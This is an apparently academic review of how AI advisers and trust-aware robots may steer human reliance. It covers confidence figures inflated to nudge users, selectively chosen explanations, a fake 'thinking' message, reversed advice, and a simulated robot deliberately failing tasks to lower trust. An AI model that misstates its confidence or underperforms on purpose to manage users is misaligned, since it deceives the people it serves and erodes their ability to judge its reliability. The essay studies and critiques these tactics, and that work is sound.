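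The direction of the resulting incentive depends on what the objective leaves out. Amin and colleagues' objective, for example, counts the team's accuracy but not the person's effort. Without the penalty for effort, solving a case in the running example is worth 1, and accepting advice that is right 90% of the time is worth 0.8. If the AI understated its confidence as 70%, the officer would open the file and solve the case, which would raise the score by 0.2. But the officer, who cares about effort, would get 0.5 instead of 0.8.

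A score can also leave out a user's wish not to know something. *Information Greenhouse* (2024) models a doctor whose patient may prefer to avoid information, including a test result. How much the doctor tells the patient about the disease influences whether the patient seeks the result. A score that counted only the quality of the patient's medical decisions would give no weight to the patient's wish not to know.

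Leaving skill or a say in the decision out of the score has the opposite effect from leaving out effort. Suppose an officer values the practice and control that come with solving a case at 0.1, which the score doesn't count. Solving is then worth 0.6 to the officer, who sensibly accepts only advice that is at least 80% likely to be right. If the model honestly reports 78% confidence, the officer solves the case and the score is 0.5. If the model reports 82% instead, the officer accepts its advice and the score rises to 0.56, but the officer also gets 0.56, less than the 0.6 from solving the case.

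The conservative officer moves only halfway towards the stated confidence, and also accepts when it is 80% or higher. Overstating 78% as 82% raises the score by 0.06 for both officers, but it corrects the conservative officer's mistake and overrides the other's reasonable preference. A system that learns only from their decisions and the team's score cannot tell the two officers apart.

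## The view that adjusting advice to the user's errors is help

Some researchers think a system should deliberately correct for its users' mistakes. If people predictably misread stated confidence, an honest figure can mislead them, and altering it to offset the error can help them make a better decision. On this view, the reliance term rewards a kind of help that more accurate predictions can't provide.

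### How people read a confidence figure

People often don't take confidence figures at face value. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether an AI's answers were right, given only its stated confidence. They estimated that participants at first treated a stated 50% as about 65%. But with feedback, most learned within 50 rounds to correct for stated confidence that was too high or too low.

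*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) uses prospect theory, which holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. On the curve the researchers used, a stated 90% feels like about 79%. They applied the curve in reverse to a model's calibrated probabilities, so that the probability people perceived would match the model's estimate. In one experiment, 150 people used rain forecasts to decide whether to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers. Decisions tracked the model more closely with the altered figures than with the calibrated ones, and reported trust didn't change. But the researchers measured agreement with the model, which doesn't necessarily mean better decisions.

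These two results conflict on which error needs correcting. The average values in Li and Steyvers's model imply that people read a stated 90% almost correctly, as 89%. A display corrected for prospect theory would make those people too trusting. Users also may not share a single misreading that a display could offset. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), some users thought an AI's confidence meant the chance that it was right, some thought it meant agreement among sources, and others thought it meant that the AI had already checked its answer.

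### A wary officer and a correct one

Suppose a wary loan officer accepts advice only when the model shows at least 90% confidence, although under the usual payoffs accepting is worthwhile from 75%. The model's label has an 85% chance of being right. If the screen shows 85%, the officer solves the case alone and the team gets 0.5. If it falsely shows 90%, the officer accepts the advice and the team gets 0.7 on average, a gain of 0.2.

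Suppose the bank adds five points to every figure on every screen, and a second officer correctly uses the 0.75 threshold. This officer accepts a label that is right 70% of the time because it now appears as 75%. The team's return falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

The change can raise the average score across both officers. If cases are spread evenly over the range of probabilities, the extra five points change the wary officer's decision on labels that are right 85–90% of the time, for an average gain of 0.25. They change the other officer's decision on labels that are right 70–75% of the time, for an average loss of 0.05. The average score rises if more than one officer in six is wary. At a bank where four officers in five had the correct threshold, training would still favour a display that made those four worse off.

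A system that had each officer's threshold could avoid this. But, as with the conservative officer and the one who valued practice, decisions alone wouldn't show whether a high threshold came from a misreading or a preference.

### Training the display on a model of the user

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this kind of correction on real people in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. They used four tasks of 32 two-choice questions each, in which participants identified the period of a painting, the US city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or a person's income level. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice marked on the same scale, and could then move their answer. Confidence increased their earnings when they were right and reduced them when they were wrong.

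The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants who had worked without help. It was less confident on difficult questions and roughly calibrated across the four tasks combined.

The researchers first collected about 7,900 responses from 246 people and used them to build an "activation-integration model." The activation stage predicts whether a person will change their answer after seeing the advice, which people did about half the time. The integration stage predicts how large the change will be if they make one. Each stage is a small neural network that takes in the person's initial confidence, the confidence of the advice, whether the advice agrees with the person's answer, and personal details such as age and education.

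They then looked for the best way to alter the displayed confidence. If q is the original confidence in the recommended answer, its log-odds are L = log(q/(1 − q)), which is 0 at 50% and grows without limit as q approaches 100%. The altered display uses

L(shown) = α × L + β

With α = 1 and β = 0, nothing changes. Raising α stretches the differences between confident and unconfident advice, while raising β gives all advice a fixed boost. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, 60% appears as 80%, and 80% appears as 92%. The researchers kept the user model fixed and searched for the α and β that made the final answers it predicted most accurate. The best β was large, so even hesitant advice looked fairly confident.

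This transform never changes which answer the system recommends. The accuracy term is therefore zero, and any gain comes entirely from how people respond.

Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 new US participants for each task and randomly showed each either the original or the altered confidence. The altered version improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks, with larger gains where the advice was more accurate. They then used the same transform, without refitting it, on new UK participants for two of the tasks. Final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher overall with the altered display.

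| Task | Accuracy of people alone | Accuracy of advice | UK gain in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 90.1% | 8.5 points |
| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% | 1.7 points |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | Not tested |
| Income | 70.1% | 78.1% | Not tested |

The gains should be larger where the advice is more accurate, because A − S, the advantage of accepting the advice over working alone, is larger there. Confident advice can also do more damage when it is wrong. In the fitted model, people were most likely to change their answers when the advice was confident and wrong, since most of them had started with the right answer.

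The researchers told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate, but it was right on about 90% of the paintings and 87% of the cities. People who believed the 80% figure had reason to rely on the advice too little, and the inflated confidence may partly have made up for that. This weakens the case that the display worked by correcting a misreading of probabilities.

Second, the researchers ran a further test with 100 people on the painting task. Some participants saw the same near-certain confidence on every question, so the display didn't show which answers were doubtful. After adjusting for differences in people's initial answers, advice raised accuracy by 29.1 points with this display, 28.5 with the fitted transform and 19.0 with the original confidence. The comparison is rough, with only about 25 people in each group, but it suggests that people mainly benefited from more forceful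 advice on this task.

Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge the ethical problem that "the AI can mislead the user" in their experiments, and they say the methods are "not currently suitable for practical use". They also describe the altered confidence as a nudge that might help people understand what a figure like 0.7 means. They think the approach could eventually be deployed, but only with an accurate model of how people behave. When they calculated the ideal display for a simulated person whose habits are fully known, it sometimes understated confidence and sometimes left it unchanged.

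### When altered confidence backfires

In another experiment, AI advice helped people less when the AI overstated its confidence. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Li, Yang and colleagues asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with the help of an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Calibrated advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points, but overconfident advice raised it by only 7.2 and underconfident advice by 6.5. Only 26% of the people given overconfident advice recognized it as overconfident.

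In that experiment, overstating confidence made people accept more advice, but too much of the extra advice they accepted was wrong. A transform fitted to advice that is right 90% of the time could therefore do harm if the advice became less accurate and nobody refitted the transform.

The best display for making a decision now may also differ from the best one for teaching a person to judge alone. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells were cancerous. In practice rounds, they saw the judgments of a 94% accurate model. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious, another saw corrected, more certain probabilities, and a third saw only labels. When participants later worked without the AI, only the group that had seen the cautious probabilities had become better calibrated. Its members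 had learned to be less certain in general, but not which cells were hard to judge. The false figures helped because they understated the model's certainty, and beginners tend to be too sure of themselves.

### Changing the explanation instead of the number

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) change what appears beside the AI's confidence figure but not the figure itself. Participants worked through 30 problems in a row. For each problem, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct one, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Laypeople (30 per condition) answered science questions, and doctors (20 per condition) diagnosed patients from their symptoms. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its accuracy.

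Trust strongly affected whether doctors accepted the AI's diagnoses. Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher.

The system responded to these extremes. When trust was below 5, it added a short explanation supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it added reasons why its answer might be wrong. The researchers measured the effects on problems where the person had initially disagreed with the AI:

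- At low trust, supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13–31% and improved accuracy by 10–19%.
- At high trust, counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10–23% and improved accuracy by 8–20%.

Always showing either kind of explanation was less helpful, and always showing supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. In a separate test with a real language model, final accuracy when trust was very high or very low was 67.8% with the adaptive explanations and 58.4% without them.

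Srinivasan and Thomason also tried slowing people down. When trust was high, a ten-second pause before the final decision reduced overreliance. When trust was low, they displayed a message for ten seconds saying that the AI was thinking, though it was doing no extra reasoning, and this didn't help. The pause and the message targeted different mistakes, so the comparison doesn't show that honest interventions work better than dishonest ones.

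In reply to the charge of manipulation, the researchers say the aim of their interventions is to recognize when trust may be hindering a user's reasoning, not to push users toward a particular behaviour. They reject misrepresenting the AI's beliefs and encourage developers to tell users that the system is modelling their trust. The false "thinking" message would be hard to defend by that standard.

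Their main method is easier to defend than altering a percentage because it gives people reasons they can examine. But the system chooses those reasons based on how much the listener trusts it, regardless of how strong the evidence is. In the main experiments, the researchers had a language model write a supporting explanation for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. A distrustful doctor could therefore see a persuasive argument for a misdiagnosis, while a trusting doctor with the same patient saw reasons to doubt it.

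The method also depends on knowing how much each person trusts the AI. Participants reported this after every problem, which few users would do in ordinary work. The researchers also tried to predict trust from the interaction history, but their best predictions had a correlation of only about 0.51 with the trust people reported. They acknowledge, too, that high trust isn't always a mistake, since the AI may be much better at the task than the user.

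### Whether an altered figure is a nudge

The word "nudge" comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) summarizes their definition as any feature of how a choice is presented that shifts behaviour without removing options or changing incentives. A well-known example is automatic enrolment in US retirement plans, which raised participation among new employees from 49% to 86%.

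The usual defence of nudging is that every choice has to be presented somehow. The bank could show its officers "85%", "fairly sure" or a green light, and each would influence them. If no display is neutral, the bank might as well choose the one that leads to the best decisions.

Some framing is unavoidable, but not every framing is acceptable. According to *Self++* (2026), the debate over nudging has shown that how the influence works and whether people can see which way it is pushing them matter more. Automatic enrolment doesn't require saying anything false, and neither does describing a treatment by its survival rate instead of its death rate, although this makes patients much more likely to consent. Showing 90% for a label that is right 85% of the time, however, misstates a fact.

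*Reaching the last mile?* (2026), which discusses chatbots for patients under EU rules, treats exaggerated certainty as manipulation. It counts "Taking your medication supports your recovery" as a nudge, but does not count a promise that the medication will prevent another stroke as one.

People also can't easily tell which way an altered display is pushing them. In Li and Yin's experiment, participants rated helpful and harmful altered explanations about as transparent and useful as ordinary ones, so they could not have told from their impressions which kind they were getting.

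A defender can answer that a figure means whatever people take it to mean. If an officer reads 90% as 85%, showing 90% accurately conveys 85%. This is a good argument when the officer misreads the number, but it doesn't cover an officer who reads it correctly and is cautious. It also fails when someone else uses the figure. If the officer copies "90%" into the loan file, an auditor may take it literally.

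### The paternalism objection

Even a correction that improves decisions can be paternalistic, because it overrides a person's judgment for their own good. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI system may redirect or resist a user's wishes for the sake of their longer-term flourishing, and who has the standing to decide what counts as flourishing. The candidates include the user, the company that built the system and democratic institutions.

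One reply is that the officer already wants to make good decisions without wasting effort, and the altered figure helps with both, so a team score doesn't impose new goals. This reply is convincing only if the score includes what the officer cares about and the designers have diagnosed the error correctly. Good intentions also don't guarantee success, since several interventions meant to improve reliance had no effect or made it worse in the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

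A better answer is to adjust advice only with the user's consent. An officer who knows that they are too cautious could ask for a display that adds five points, much as some people set their watches five minutes fast. *Self++* would require systems to label every nudge, link it to the user's own goals, let the user adjust it or turn it off, and get explicit consent for high-stakes choices. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* likewise rejects "covertly misreporting model uncertainty" and argues that the model's calibrated probability should stay available and any altered signal should be explicit.

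Telling users about the adjustment might weaken the effect, however. In a second experiment with 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on its answers. This time 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognized that it was overconfident. They accepted less wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice, and their final results were no better. The experiment doesn't show whether a correction would still work if users had asked for it, because these participants learned of a defect in their AI rather than choosing a correction for a weakness of their own.

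## What separates calibrating reliance from manipulating it

Researchers usually define calibration by the level of trust or reliance a person ends up with, while philosophers usually define manipulation by how an influence works, so the same display can meet both definitions. For example, a bank that adds five points to every confidence figure it shows its officers may be both calibrating their reliance and manipulating them.

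### Trust that matches the system

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what a machine can do. A model's confidence can be calibrated when its users' trust isn't, since they may ignore its confidence figures. Trust that matches a model's average performance can still be of little use. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues that people need to recognize when a system is more or less reliable and adjust to each situation, which shifting their average level of trust doesn't achieve.

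*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 papers and found many overlapping terms, including calibrated, warranted, justified and responsible trust. It defines trust as appropriate when a person's belief about the AI's trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness. Neither this definition nor the usual measurements account for how the person came to hold that belief. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in much the same way, for example by counting how often people follow the AI.

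*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trust as warranted if the system's trustworthiness caused it. In its example, a user trusts a model because it has a polished interface. A developer with a large budget may pay for both a good interface and a good model, so the two often go together. But the user's trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent and never fails, because the user would trust it just as much if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same.

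Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. One is the system's reasoning, when the user can follow it and it matches the user's own idea of good reasoning. The other is the system's behaviour, as shown by a track record or a well-designed test. They also insist that people trust a system to do some particular thing, which they call a contract. A loan officer might have good grounds to trust a model's accuracy and none to trust its fairness.

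Mehrotra and colleagues accept that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. A shopper who trusts an honest website because it looks professional is right to trust it but does so for a poor reason.

### Three reasons for the same caution

Guo and colleagues separate two mistakes that a person can make with AI advice. The person can misjudge how likely the AI is to be right, or judge that correctly and then choose badly. The difference appears in a 1994 experiment that Mehrotra and colleagues describe, in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Guo and colleagues add that an apparent mistake may not be one, because the researcher may have assumed payoffs that the person doesn't share.

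Any of these could explain the wary loan officer described earlier, who accepts a label only when the screen shows at least 90%, although under the bank's payoffs accepting is worthwhile from 75%. Imagine three such officers:

- A suspicious officer assumes that the model exaggerates and subtracts 15 points from every figure, so a stated 85% looks like 70%.
- A strict officer believes the 85% but insists on 90% out of habit.
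- An accountable officer has to answer for bad loans, so a mistake costs this officer four units instead of one. By the threshold formula, 90% is then exactly the right place to draw the line.

If the screen shows 90% for a label that is right 85% of the time, all three officers accept it. The suspicious officer and the strict officer each gain 0.2 on average. The accountable officer loses 0.25, because with those stakes accepting is worth 0.25 and solving the case is worth 0.5. A bank that looked only at acceptance rates and its own payoffs would count all three acceptances as successes.

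### Why the right level of reliance is not enough

Reliance can also reach the right level for reasons that won't keep it there. Suppose two officers accept a group of labels that are right 85% of the time, one because the model's track record is good and the other because its messages sound warm and assured. Under the bank's payoffs, both earn 0.7 per case. Then a software update lowers the model's accuracy on these cases to 65%. The officer who follows the track record notices, goes back to solving the cases and earns 0.5 per case, while the officer who responds to the tone keeps accepting the labels and earns 0.3.

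Before the update, no measure of reliance or team performance would have distinguished the two. Jacovi and colleagues propose distinguishing them by measuring people's trust, changing how trustworthy the model really is, for instance by handicapping it, and measuring their trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of their trust was warranted. This is a practical problem with language models. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that these models can sound confident, warm and empathetic whether or not they are competent.

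However, this experiment cannot detect a display that inflates the model's confidence by five points. The displayed figure still falls when the model becomes less sure, and a wary officer still responds. The officer's trust depends on the model's reliability and so counts as warranted, even though every figure on the screen is false. Ruling out such cases requires a definition of manipulation as well as one of calibration.

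### What philosophers mean by manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in 2026, begins with ten ordinary tactics that people call manipulative. They include exaggerating an option's advantages, nagging, and making someone doubt their own judgment so that they rely on the manipulator's advice. Noggle sorts most definitions of manipulation into three rough groups, which treat it as trickery, as pressure, or as influence that bypasses reason.

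Trickery means getting someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unjustified fear or too much attention to something unimportant. An adviser that hid its uncertainty would be using trickery. Pressure means making it burdensome to refuse, without going as far as coercion. A bank that made officers write a page of justification each time they overruled the model would be pressuring them to accept its advice without deceiving them.

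Bypassing reason is harder to define. None of the ten tactics completely bypasses the target's thinking, so a literal reading leaves out most of what people call manipulation. A reading that covers every non-rational influence includes too much, such as dressing up for an interview. Massimo Renzo's 2025 version avoids both problems. In his view, manipulators use a person's reasoning but interfere with it, so that the person either fails to do what they have reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The strict officer who accepts a sound label because of an inflated figure has done the right thing for the wrong reason. So has the shopper who trusts an honest website for its looks, though nobody need have interfered with the shopper's reasoning.

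*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) offers an influential definition of manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by exploiting vulnerabilities in how they decide. The influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to work out what was affecting them. A manipulator can do this by lying, or by playing on emotions or mental shortcuts.

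By this definition, the bank's paperwork isn't manipulation, since every officer can see it. Noggle considers such cases a problem for the hidden-influence view, because people commonly call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, and both are easy to notice. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation.

Whether a display is manipulative also depends on what is hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them. An officer whose bank secretly adds five points may still know that the bank wants good decisions with little effort. The bank is then hiding its method but not its objective, so the display is manipulative according to Susser and colleagues but perhaps not by this narrower definition.

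### Four criteria for AI systems

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) build their account around incentive, intent, covertness and harm, and find problems with all four.

Carroll and colleagues borrow their definition of incentive from Everitt and colleagues, who built it on causal diagrams. Manipulation doesn't require an incentive, since in principle a randomly initialized system could manipulate someone without one. But Carroll and colleagues expect incentives to cause much of the manipulation that systems learn, so they consider changing the incentive a useful precaution even if the definition of manipulation doesn't mention incentives.

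A system has intent, in this sense, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, even if it has no mind. One possible test is to change how people respond to the system and see whether it changes its behaviour in a way that preserves its influence. But researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent or how much of it manipulation requires.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking them whether they are aware is unreliable, because they may misunderstand the system and the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

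Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, a system harms a person if the person would have been better off had it not acted. To apply this definition, somebody has to decide what would have happened otherwise and which changes in a person are bad. A program that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises, for example, is supposed to change what the student believes. Another difficulty is that, by this definition, the same false 90% harms the accountable officer but not the other two officers.

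### Five tests

These accounts suggest five questions to ask about any influence on reliance:

- Beliefs: does the person end up with truer beliefs about the AI?
- Evidence: does the influence work through evidence of how reliable the AI is?
- Disclosure: would it still work if the person knew about it?
- Endorsement: would the person approve of it if they understood it?
- Goals: whose goal does it serve?

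The belief test depends on what the person ends up believing, which may have little to do with whether each statement was true. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane and tells them about real plane crashes. False figures, in turn, can make a belief more accurate. The suspicious officer reads an honest 85% as 70% and a false 90% as 75%, which is closer to the truth. The strict officer, who had believed the correct 85%, now believes the false 90%. The suspicious officer's broader belief that the model's figures are too high also becomes more accurate, but only because the screen now shows inflated figures.

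The evidence test is close to Jacovi and colleagues' idea of warranted trust, but it needs to cover the quality of the evidence as well as the causal link. Adding five points to a figure distorts it as a signal of reliability. Near-certain confidence on every question, as in one of Vodrahalli and colleagues' painting experiments, doesn't show which answers are doubtful.

Disclosure separates these displays from honest ones more clearly. An officer who learns about the extra five points can subtract them, and the effect disappears. Similarly, people accepted less of an overconfident AI's wrong advice when Li and colleagues told them it was overconfident. But if the figures are accurate and the bank shows them to get officers to rely on the model at the right times, learning this gives an officer no reason to behave differently.

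The test doesn't settle how much to disclose. Carroll and colleagues note that people may be unaware of how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is operating, and they doubt that any one of these matters in every context. For confidence figures, the useful disclosure is the rule that produces the number. An officer told "we add five points" could correct for the adjustment, but "we trained this model on team performance" would be too vague to help. A more serious limitation is that full disclosure doesn't stop some objectionable influences. The bank's paperwork would discourage officers from overruling the model just as well if the bank announced that this was its purpose.

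Endorsement fills some of that gap, since officers would probably object to the paperwork. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users in advance how they would like a system to influence them, and asking again afterwards whether they approve of the change. Approval given in advance is better evidence, because the system's influence may have produced the later approval. For example, an officer who has lost the skill to assess a file alone has good reason to approve of relying on the model.

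Carroll and colleagues also argue that influence is persuasion when the person is aware of it and meaningfully agrees, and coercion when the person is aware but doesn't agree. Advance consent doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. An officer who asks for five extra points in January may have forgotten about them by June. The officer has agreed to the rule but is no longer aware of it, which is partly why the display works.

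The goal test can rule out a system that raises reliance to make its developer money, but it is less decisive when the system is scored on the quality of the user's own decisions. The bank's payoffs match the strict officer's goals but not the accountable officer's. Even a perfect match wouldn't satisfy Renzo, who argues that manipulating someone to advance their own goal still denies them the freedom to choose whether and how to pursue it.

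### Five cases

In the table, stretched confidence is the display with five points added. Selective explanation is Srinivasan and Thomason's method of showing people who distrust the AI reasons for its answer, and showing people who trust it a lot reasons against its answer. In deliberate failure, a robot fails at a task on purpose so that an overconfident partner will trust it less. In reversed advice, a system recommends the opposite of its best estimate because its model of a distrustful user predicts that the user will do the reverse of what is recommended. The entries are judgments, and several depend on the person.

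| Case | Truer beliefs about the AI? | Works through evidence? | Survives disclosure? | Would the person endorse it? | Whose goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest confidence | Yes, if the person reads figures correctly | Yes | Yes | Usually | The person's, if the score reflects it |
| Stretched confidence | Only if the person discounts the figures | Partly, since the figure still follows the model's confidence | No | Perhaps, if they asked for it | The person's, if they are too cautious by their own standards |
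| Selective explanation | Not necessarily | Partly: the reasons may be sound, but trust determines which ones appear | Probably | Probably, if told in advance | The person's, if their trust is misplaced |
| Deliberate failure | Perhaps about overall reliability, but not about the task | No, the evidence is staged | No | Perhaps as an agreed drill | The person's, if they trusted too much |
| Reversed advice | No | No, it works through distrust | No | Unlikely | The person's, for this one decision |

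Only honest confidence does well throughout, but how well it does depends on the reader. A suspicious officer who sees an honest 85% still underestimates the model.

Selective explanation keeps more of its effect after disclosure than stretched confidence does, because a doctor who knows the rule can still weigh the reasons, but can no longer treat a one-sided list as a sign that the evidence is one-sided. Mirsky and colleagues make the general point that selective disclosure can change someone's decision even when every disclosed fact is true. The method is therefore easier to defend if the user knows that the system selects which side to show.

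A robot that fails on purpose can make a person's overall trust in it more accurate while misleading them about when to trust it. Suppose a person thinks a robot succeeds 95% of the time and the true figure is 80%. A staged failure may bring their estimate closer to the truth, but they will also conclude that the robot struggles with the task it failed on purpose, and may take over jobs that it does well.

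Measured reliance can be the same whether a system gives honest advice or reverses it. Suppose there are two routes, the system identifies the better one 90% of the time, and the user always does the opposite of what it recommends. Honest advice puts the user on the better route 10% of the time, and reversed advice does so 90% of the time. Measured reliance is zero in both cases because the user never follows the advice. Reversing the advice improves the user's results, but it also gives the user a stronger reason to ignore the system in future, because the recommended route is then the worse one 90% of the time.

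### Whether a trained system can manipulate without intent

The accounts differ most on systems that nobody designed to mislead. Susser and colleagues' definition requires intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tries variations of an interface and keeps those that increase a target behaviour. The algorithm could end up with features that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. The same could happen at the bank that tests ten advisers and keeps the one whose team performs best.

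According to Noggle, one could drop the requirement of intent, deny that the algorithm manipulates anyone, or say that it does so in a looser sense. One could also blame designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it. Michael Klenk argues that influence is manipulative when the influencer disregards whether the method reveals reasons to the person.

Klenk's account describes team scoring well, since the reliance term gives the same reward for a good reason as for a flattering tone. But if training on a team score happened to produce honest confidence figures, they would come from the same indifference to how people are influenced, and Klenk's account would seem to make honest advice manipulative. The account therefore works better as a criticism of the training objective than as a way to judge individual messages.

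Designers also can't excuse manipulation by arguing that no display is neutral, which is the usual defence of nudging. Noggle answers that defence with the example of a crowded subway train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other but still have no right to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

### Whether a well-meant deception counts

If the extra five points do help the officer, some definitions would not count the bank as manipulating the officer. Anne Barnhill describes manipulation as making someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of an ideal in ways that are typically or likely not in their self-interest. Susser and colleagues' definition has no condition about self-interest. They think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers, but that the benefit might justify it. They also distinguish nudges that exploit people's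 weaknesses from nudges that correct them, but their examples of acceptable correction, such as nutrition labels, are in plain view, so a hidden correction falls between the two kinds.

Much of this disagreement is about whether the definition of manipulation should include a moral judgment. If the definition includes harm, calling the display manipulative already implies a judgment against it. Noggle treats whether an act is manipulative and whether it is wrong as separate questions, and reports that few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. In his example, a man manipulates a friend into keeping her resolution to stay away from an abusive partner. He may have done the right thing on balance, but it would still have been better to find another way. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't even typically bad, because people use mild forms of it all the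 time to put each other at ease.

For a system that advises many people, a definition of manipulation that leaves out harm is more practical. The bank can check whether the screen shows a false figure. Whether the false 90% helps depends on whether the officer is suspicious, strict or accountable, which the bank can't tell from their decisions.

Noggle's point about finding another way also applies here, because the bank could give the officers reasons instead of a false figure. It could show the suspicious officer that labels marked 85% have been right 85% of the time. It could show the strict officer that, under the bank's payoffs, accepting such a label earns 0.7 and solving the case earns 0.5. If these reasons persuade them, both officers make the same gain as they would from the false figure. The accountable officer can look at the same information, see that it leaves out the personal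 consequences of a mistake, and go on solving the case. A well-meant deception is easier to justify when there is no time to give reasons, or when the person has understood them and still can't act on them.

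## Whether robots that maximize team reward manage human trust

Robotics researchers have tested the incentive directly by writing planners that treat a person's trust as part of the task, alongside the objects on the table, and choose the sequence of actions expected to earn the team the most reward. With real people, these planners have mostly built trust through genuine successes and requests for help. In simulation, they have also failed on purpose and recommended the opposite of their best estimate.

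### Planning around a hidden state

The usual tool is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which describes a series of decisions where the robot can't see everything that matters. The robot keeps a probability for each possible value of the hidden part and updates them as it makes observations. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward over the remaining steps. An action that earns nothing now can still be the best choice if it reveals something useful or changes what happens later.

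Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, made trust the hidden part. In their task, a robot arm clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the arm reaches for an object, the person either lets it continue or steps in and moves the object themselves. The team's reward depends on the object and the outcome:

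| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers used responses from 222 people to estimate how trust changes after each success or failure, and how trust affects the decision to step in. In the fitted model, a person with more trust expects the robot to succeed more often, and the chance of letting it try rises smoothly with the expected reward. Someone who thinks the robot has a 50% chance of succeeding with the glass lets it try about 5% of the time. At 75% they let it try half the time, and at 90% about 86% of the time. The support for this link between trust and stepping in is modest, because the model fit people's choices only slightly better than one that ignored trust.

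The researchers then compared the trust-aware planner with one that ignored trust, using 201 people who watched videos online and 20 who worked with a real robot arm. The robot always succeeded in these experiments. The planner that ignored trust went for the glass first because it carried the highest reward, and wary participants often stopped it. The trust-aware planner began with the bottles and left the glass until last. Online, people working with it stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In person, they never stepped in for the can and stepped in 71% less often for the glass. Teams with the trust-aware planner scored significantly higher in both experiments.

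This is a fairly harmless kind of trust management. The participants had trusted a capable robot too little, and the robot changed their behaviour by succeeding at real work. Moving three plastic bottles is weak evidence that an arm can hold a wine glass, but the planner didn't use the easy objects to win trust the robot didn't deserve. When Chen and colleagues simulated an arm that would drop the glass nine times in ten, the planner started with the glass, because people are most likely to step in before they have seen the robot succeed.

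### Failing on purpose

The researchers then let the simulated robot fail deliberately with any object and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3. In the resulting plan, the robot starts with the can to test the simulated person's trust. If the person steps in, their trust is already low, and the robot goes for the glass. If the person lets it continue, the robot infers that they trust it too much. It then deliberately drops the bottles and reaches for the glass last, when the person has become more likely to step in.

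Dropping the bottles can increase the total reward by making the person more likely to step in at the glass. An attempt at the glass is worth −7.8 on average, a loss the person can avoid by stepping in, while dropping all three bottles gives up at most 0.9. Ignoring the small discount on later rewards, the drops are worthwhile if they make the person about 12 percentage points more likely to step in. With the original reward of 1 per bottle, the increase would have to be 38 points. The plan therefore depends on the drops losing little reward, as well as on the person trusting the robot too much.

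Over 10,000 simulated runs, this planner earned an average of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a planner that maximized trust instead of team reward, so more trust isn't always better for the team. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) found a similar gap, with the highest productivity in the scenario with the lowest trust. But Chen and colleagues' comparison doesn't show how much the deliberate failures added. Measuring that would require a comparison with a robot that maximizes team reward but can't fail on purpose.

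The researchers also point out that their robot arm can't speak, whereas human teammates can tell each other what to expect. A robot that could say "I usually drop glasses" might have protected the glass without dropping any bottles as a warning.

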